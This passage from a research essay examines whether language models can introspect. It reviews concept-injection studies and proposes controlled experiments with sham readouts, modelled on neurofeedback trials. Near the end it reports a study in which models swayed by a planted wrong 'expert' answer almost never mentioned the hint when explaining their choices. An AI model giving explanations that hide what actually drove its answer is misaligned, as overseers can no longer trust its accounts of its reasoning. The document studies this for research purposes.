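Macar and colleagues also found that models can detect more than they normally report. They removed a direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's hidden states, since training may have led the model to deny having inner states. At one injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a vector that raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points, without any false alarms, when it was always present. The vector seems mainly to make the model more likely to report what it has already detected.

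A failure to report an injection is therefore weak evidence that the model can't detect it. A success is also harder to interpret, because researchers who try many prompts and settings will find some that work well by chance or for reasons unrelated to introspection.

### How a model detects an injection

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B arrives at its answer. They found features, which they call gates, that promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. In earlier layers, soon after the injection, they found a very large number of "evidence carriers", which become more active as the injection gets stronger. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but the carriers all suppress many of the same gates. With the gates suppressed, the model no longer defaults to "no" and can report an injection.

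The researchers tested this by changing the gates directly. When they injected concepts but reset the most important gates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into normal ones, the model falsely reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Switching off the features that most strongly promote "yes" made no meaningful difference.

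This is the best evidence that the model really detects injections and isn't just biased towards answering "yes". The ability seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared when the developers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies.

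The process seems to be a general detector of disturbances, as Lederman and Mahowald's results would suggest. It responds to disturbances in many directions, and the model uses largely separate mechanisms in later layers to name the concept. This also fits the argument in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a simple detector of unusual states could report tampering without representing it as tampering.

An alarm of this kind would help little in the "bank" example. Nobody has tampered with the hidden state at "bank", so there is nothing unusual to detect, whether the user pastes in the real list or the invented one. To tell the lists apart, a model would need access to the content of an ordinary state.

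### Reports that follow one part of the state

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers more evidence about whether a model can identify the content of an injected thought. Anthropic's researchers began Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply with a claim that it had detected an injected thought, then let it name the thought. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant". When they injected the lens vector for another word, such as "lightning", while the model read the user's message, it named that word on most trials. It did not say "lightning" earlier in its reply, so the injection affected the report without making the model say the word at every opportunity.

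They also split the vectors for various concepts into a combination of a few lens vectors, which accounted for only about 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another as it was about to answer. Swapping the lens part brought the new item into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The lens finds directions that lead to words, so their influence on what the model says isn't surprising, but it is surprising that the remainder had so little effect when it held about 93% of the variance.

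If a model's reports depend mostly on the part of a hidden state that the lens can read, the model might be able to check a lens readout well. But its agreement would not independently confirm the readout, because both would depend on the same small part of the state. If that part misrepresented the model's processing, the model would probably agree with the misleading readout.

The researchers' experiment with a Spanish passage, described earlier, shows that this can happen. Swapping the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" changed what the model reported about the passage, but not the language it used to continue the text. After the swap, the model also gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" and the franc as the currency before the euro. But when the researchers put a French sentence into the Spanish text and asked whether the language changed partway through, the model still noticed.

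Across eight passages, the swap changed the reports and the related inferences on essentially every trial, and left the other two tasks largely unchanged. So some of the model's information about the language controlled its writing but not its reports. If the model had been shown an accurate readout of that information ("Spanish"), it would presumably have rejected the readout and kept writing in Spanish. A model could similarly check "river" against the part of its state that it can report, and be wrong about what led to its first answer.

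### Explaining one's own hidden states

A model could also check a readout by producing its own description of the hidden state and comparing the two. In 2025, Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to produce such descriptions, and these models explained their own hidden states better than other models did. *Can LLMs Introspect?* attributes this advantage to the models already working in the right format.

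The same paper discusses models that were trained to predict their own behaviour and predicted it better than other models did. It suggests that they may simply run the relevant computation again and use the result as their prediction. This would give them privileged access without requiring them to represent anything about their own states.

These explanations are plausible and are good reasons not to infer a special faculty of introspection, but they are weaker objections to the idea that a model can check a readout. A person who checks a translation from their native language has a real advantage from knowing the language, even without special insight into themselves. If a model can read its own format better than others can, it might likewise detect that "river" is a poor description of its state. But these models were trained for the task, so their success is weak evidence that an ordinary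 chatbot could check a list that a user pastes in.

### Assessments from late 2026

In two recent studies, researchers asked models where an injection took place rather than whether there was one, which avoids a bias towards answering "yes". In September 2026, Zou and colleagues showed three fairly small models ten labelled tokens. They injected a concept at one of the tokens or at none, and the model had to reply with that token's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the reply, so the model couldn't use its own earlier words as a clue.

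| Model | Named the right token after an injection | Said "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten tokens would be right 10% of the time. These figures are averages over six kinds of label, and the results for some labels were poor. With digits in a random order, Llama said "none" on only 13% of the trials without an injection. The researchers had also selected the 300 concepts that each model located most accurately in earlier trials, so the table shows how the models perform on favourable concepts.

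Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads that contribute to these answers. A group of 32 in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a location, and one or two heads in a later layer help select which location it reports. When the researchers injected a concept at one token but redirected the later heads to another, the models most often named the second token, though less consistently in Gemma.

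One control replaced one of the ten tokens with the concept's name, without an injection. The models rarely picked out the name. This partly answers the gaslight objection, because an out-of-place word did not have the same effect as an injection. But a single odd word is a much milder manipulation than telling a model that it is obsessed with something.

In November 2026, Rubin and colleagues published the study of OLMo 3, which found that a simple classifier could locate an injection long before the model could report it. They tested versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters and found that the signal the classifier uses doesn't depend on training. In the untrained 32-billion-parameter model, whose weights were random, the classifier picked the right sentence out of nine 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they shuffled the correct answers. In other untrained networks, it could locate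 strong injections above chance after 256 further tokens of text.

A large injection therefore leaves a trace that spreads through the network and is easy to find. A model could learn to report that trace without being able to examine its own processing more generally. Accuracy also depended heavily on the injection layer. The finished 32-billion-parameter model was right 89.6% of the time when the researchers injected a vector at the first layer, but only 37.7% when they injected it a few layers later. In both cases, the vector was four times as large as a typical hidden state. The association with rivers at "bank" would be far smaller and part of the model's normal processing.

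The broadest assessment is *LLM Introspection*, a review by Shiller (2026). Shiller repeated existing injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results explanations other than introspection could account for. The review also examines how far accurate answers depend on models' tendency to deny having mental states. Shiller calls the overall results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection, which generally undermines the case for it.

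Shiller thinks a definite answer isn't yet possible, because the models most likely to have this ability belong to the leading AI companies and outsiders can't examine them directly. These include Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which did best in Lindsey's experiments. Since similar behaviour in open models often has a simpler explanation, Shiller argues that researchers with access to the companies' models now have to show that those models are different.

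## An experiment that would separate the explanations

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared how models respond to readouts, in words, of their own hidden states and to sham readouts, which carry the same "this came from you" label but come from somewhere else. But researchers have used most parts of this experiment for other purposes.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the hidden states of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. The study had an unusually full set of controls: sham runs with no alteration, runs with random alterations, and an unaltered copy of the model that saw only the text. In the largest batch, with 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs, the models' reports separated the two with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that Ferrara had trained to report such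 alterations scored about 1.0, so the test could have detected the ability.

These models didn't notice an alteration unaided, but they never saw a description of their states, so they might still recognise an accurate readout.

### Sham feedback in people

Neurofeedback research in people has a similar problem. A patient may improve because they learned to control a brain signal, or because they expected to improve and a machine kept reporting success. *A Guide to Literature Informed Decisions* cites research in which sham feedback treated insomnia as effectively as real feedback. It also counts 53 published brain-scanning studies that lacked a proper control.

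One solution is "yoked" feedback. *A randomised controlled trial of amygdala fMRI-neurofeedback versus sham-feedback in borderline-personality disorder* describes a trial in which people in the control group see feedback recorded from an earlier participant. Neither they nor the investigator knows this. The groups then differ only in whether the feedback follows the person's own brain activity. *A protocol for MIndfulness-based Neurofeedback to augment DBT psychotherapy for adults* notes that yoking gives both groups equal apparent success, which matters because success can affect motivation and expectations.

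A single control is rarely enough, so *The Potential of Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy-Based Neurofeedback* recommends combining several to separate the specific effect of the feedback from everything else. Readouts also need several controls, because the user's prompt in the "bank" example combines four words, a claim that a tool computed them, and a claim that they describe the model reading them.

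### Changing the words and the label

The nearest equivalent of yoked feedback is a sham readout. The user could run the tool on "bank" in "They robbed the bank", get "loan, cashier, vault, money", and show the model this list as a readout of its processing of "They met at the bank at noon". If the sham list moves the answer towards finance as easily as the real list moves it towards the river, the model is probably not checking either list against its internal states.

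The sham should come from the same tool and layer as the real list, so that it looks equally authentic, but its content must differ. A list taken from another sentence about a bank might also include "river", which would make it a poor sham. *Activity or connectivity?*, a study of neurofeedback in Huntington's disease, checked its sham feedback afterwards and found that control participants' own brain signals barely correlated with the signals they had been shown.

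The next control is the plain list from the log-odds example, shown without the label. If the shift is smaller, the label caused part of it. This control can't separate the effect of the tool's authority from the effect of the claim that the readout describes the model's own states, because the label conveys both.

To separate the two explanations, the user can give the model its true readout but say that it came from another model. The technical explanation stays the same, and only the stated source changes. If the answer shifts just as much as when the readout is labelled "yours", the stated source doesn't matter. If it shifts less, the label alone may account for the difference, in which case labelling a sham readout "yours" would add as much influence as labelling a real one that way.

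*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* shows the value of varying a tool's description separately from its output. Models in that study rated their distress an average of 1.17 points lower on a seven-point scale after using a tool described as relieving strain. When the tool kept that description but returned a more neutral message, the ratings still fell by 1.29 points, so the description was enough to produce the whole effect.

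A prompt with no readout is a useful baseline but a weak control, because the model can detect that the readout is missing. *Neurofeedback-Linked Suppression of Cortical β Bursts Speeds Up Movement Initiation* similarly rejected a no-feedback group because participants and experimenters would have known who was in it. The study instead replayed recordings from people outside it. Whoever grades the model's answers should likewise not know which readout the model was given.

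### Changing the reader

The user can also give a different model the whole transcript, including the first answer and the label. If that model switches to "riverside" equally often, the switch doesn't require access to the first model's states. If it switches less often, it may just be less suggestible. Baldelli and colleagues addressed this problem in their neurofeedback study by having each model act on both its own scores and the other models' scores.

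Asking about "bank" in a fresh conversation that contains only the list tests whether its words can produce the riverside answer without the original cached states. A strong preference for the riverside would show that they can. A weaker preference would be harder to interpret, because the new conversation lacks the sentence and the first answer as well as the cached states. Pasting that text back in would also restore the states.

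The read, edit and rerun form of the loop needs its own controls, because a strong edit is likely to change the answer no matter who chose it. The task should have a correct answer, so that researchers can measure whether the model's edits help. They can compare its edits with ones chosen at random from the same readout, and with ones chosen by another model that saw the same readout and question. If the model's edits help more than the random ones, that would show it can pick a sensible concept from the readout. To suggest that the model used anything more than the readout, its edits would also have to beat the other model's consistently across tasks, because one model may be better at a particular task.

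All the edits should also be equally disruptive. Ferrara points out that a random vector usually disrupts the model less than a meaningful one of the same length, so it is better to adjust the random vector until it changes the model's output by a similar amount than to match their lengths. This may be difficult, since Ferrara managed it for only one of the eight models and overshot on a second.

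### Changing the state but not the text

The controls on the text and the reader don't vary the hidden state alone. Yoked feedback works in people because two people can have different brain activity while watching the same display. In a language model, identical text produces identical hidden states. If the text varies, any difference in the answer could come from the text.

Researchers therefore have to change the state directly, and they can use concept injection to do it. While the model reads "bank", they add a vector for rivers to its internal state in half the trials and a vector for finance in the other half. They write the first answer themselves and use it in every trial, because an answer written by the model could reveal the injected concept. They then show the model one of two fixed lists, "river, shore, water" or "loan, cashier, vault", and present it as a readout of the model's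 own state.

Each list is now accurate in one state and false in the other, so true and false readouts contain exactly the same words. *Neurofeedback and attention modulate somatosensory alpha oscillations but not pain perception* describes a partly similar design in people. Participants focused on their right or left hand and received real feedback in one session and sham feedback in another, with the same instructions in both.

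The injection should stop before the readout appears. Otherwise, as Ferrara notes, the injection could change how the model reads the question, so that it would in effect be answering a slightly different one. The researchers must also keep the cache from the injected run, because rebuilding it from the text would erase the injection.

They should also check that the tool produces river words in the river state and finance words in the finance state. *I built a web tool* (July 2026) reports that the Jacobian lens improved a lot on the logit lens for Llama and Qwen models but barely at all for Pythia models, so a lens that works on one model may be of little use on another. A good tool should also describe the state correctly when given false information about it. In *Models are blind outside the J-space*, an experimenter injected a vector for France and told a natural language autoencoder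 that the vector meant "ocean", but the autoencoder still described France.

### A two-by-two example

In an invented experiment of this kind, the model says "riverside" at the following rates.

| | River readout | Finance readout |
|---|---|---|
| River state | 80% | 40% |
| Finance state | 65% | 15% |

The text effect is the difference between the averages of the two columns:

text effect = (80 + 65)/2 − (40 + 15)/2 = 72.5 − 27.5 = 45 points

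The state effect is the difference between the averages of the two rows:

state effect = (80 + 40)/2 − (65 + 15)/2 = 60 − 40 = 20 points

With 400 independent trials in each cell, the standard error of the state effect would be about 2 points, so chance would not explain a 20-point effect. The text is the same in both rows, so the effect must come through the cache. This is good evidence that the direct route affects the answer. A real experiment would need many sentences, since "They met at the bank at noon" might be unusual.

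A state that represents rivers can make "riverside" more likely in the same way that a state representing spiders makes "8" more likely when the question is about legs. The model doesn't need to represent the river state as a state, or as its own, so this effect is not evidence of self-knowledge. Ferrara calls it first-order leakage, and contrasts it with second-order access, in which one part of the computation reads or summarises the state of another.

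A model that checks its readouts could produce the same kind of table. Suppose a model answers "riverside" 50% of the time in both states without a readout. It accepts a readout only if the readout fits its state, and accepting one moves the rate 30 points toward the readout's meaning. The rate would then be 80% when the state and readout are both river, 50% when they differ, and 20% when both are finance, which gives a text effect and a state effect of 30 points each. A model that never checks its readouts would produce the same four rates if a river state and a river readout each added 15 points to a starting rate of 50% and their finance equivalents each subtracted 15.

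Trials without a readout would help to tell these two models apart. The first would answer "riverside" 50% of the time in both states, and the second would do so 65% of the time in the river state and 35% in the finance state. The labels would also help, because a model that checks claims about itself should be more likely to compare the list with its own state when the list is labelled "yours" than when it is labelled "another model's". If the state effect is the same under both labels, leakage is the better explanation.

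### Asking whether the readout fits

A stronger test would be to ask the model directly whether the list fits what it computed at "bank". For a list of river words, the correct answer is "yes" if the model's state represents the river sense and "no" if it represents the finance sense. Neither the list nor the state alone determines the answer, so to do well the model has to respond to whether they match.

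The prompt should direct the model to its earlier state. For example, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a study of injected pain states, told models that researchers might or might not have altered their activations. It asked them to attend to the state they were in while processing an earlier message, and to ignore the message's content and their own answer.

A model that always says "yes" will accept every true readout, so researchers also need to count how often it accepts false ones. Ferrara uses a standard measure from psychology that takes account of both:

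d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the rate of "yes" to true readouts, F is the rate of "yes" to false ones, and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. If the model accepts 62% of true readouts and 48% of false ones, d′ is 0.31 − (−0.05) = 0.36. If it accepts both equally often, d′ is 0.

The researchers should also record the model's stated confidence, because a "yes" or "no" alone could hide some sensitivity to the state. In Ferrara's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer about whether anything had changed on every trial that could be scored, but its confidence separated altered runs from sham ones with a score of 0.647.

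The model must then outperform a different model that receives the same text. In the injection experiment, the other model should do no better than chance, because the transcript is the same whichever state the researchers injected. If it does better, something in the text reveals which state was injected. The test is harder with ordinary readouts, where nobody has injected anything, because another model can often guess which of two lists came from a given sentence.

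The other model should also have a fair chance to learn the task. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) made a similar comparison using models trained to explain behaviour. A second model trained to explain the first scored 78.5%, lower than the first model scored at explaining itself. This is a precedent for a model having an advantage over an outsider, but these models had been trained for the task, and explaining behaviour is different from checking a list against a hidden state.

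Success could still come from leakage, where the river state makes any list about rivers seem more fitting and so makes "yes" more likely. Researchers could test this by asking whether the list fits *another* model's processing of the sentence. If the injected state raises the rate of "yes" just as much for that question, the model isn't specifically checking a claim about itself.

### A rule that would pass

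Suppose a model passes all of these tests. Its success would still not settle the matter, because a rule as simple as the size detector in *Can LLMs Introspect?* might do as well. That rule can be written as:

if ‖h‖ > c, report "my activations were altered"

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state and c is a fixed threshold. For example, if ordinary states have a length of about 100, injections raise it to about 130, and c is 115, the rule detects all of these injections. But it would also report tampering if an unusual sentence produced a state of length 120, and it would miss an injection that left the length at 100.

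A similar rule could pass the matching test by measuring how far the cached state at "bank" points along the directions for the words in the list, and producing "yes" whenever the total is high enough. Attention already works by comparing stored numbers with new ones, so a model could plausibly learn such a rule without a special mechanism for self-knowledge. The rule would be more accurate than any outsider without access to the cache.

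This rule would do more than the tampering alarm, because it would compare the content of a state with a claim about that content. It could help catch a faulty tool. Whether it amounts to self-knowledge depends on whether the model treats the result as information about its own processing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel compare the problem to a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. The bend varies reliably with temperature, but calling it a representation of temperature explains little unless some larger system uses it as one.

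Their signs of a second-order representation apply here too. For instance, the mechanism should also work for states that nobody has injected, and a bad readout should lead the model to ignore the tool. Researchers could also look for a mechanism they can disable so that the model no longer recognises its readouts but still understands "bank" normally. Finding one would suggest that the checking is separate from the processing it checks.

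Such evidence needs its own controls. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a note that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. The note made three models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their choice, three of the four models tested mentioned the note at most 1.8% of the time. Eftekharizadeh then looked for signs that the explanations still depended on the note.

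In the most promising case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the hidden states that identified the note's suggestion very accurately, and editing the states along it affected the explanation. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels, which no longer matched the notes, produced 61–76% of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on what the note suggested.

The matching test needs the same check. If researchers find a direction that seems to carry the verdict "this readout fits my state", they should fit another to scrambled verdicts and make edits of the same size along both. Edits along the real direction should have a clearly larger effect. If they don't, the researchers haven't shown that the model uses that direction. As Eftekharizadeh points out, though, the model might still use the information through a part of the network they haven't tested.
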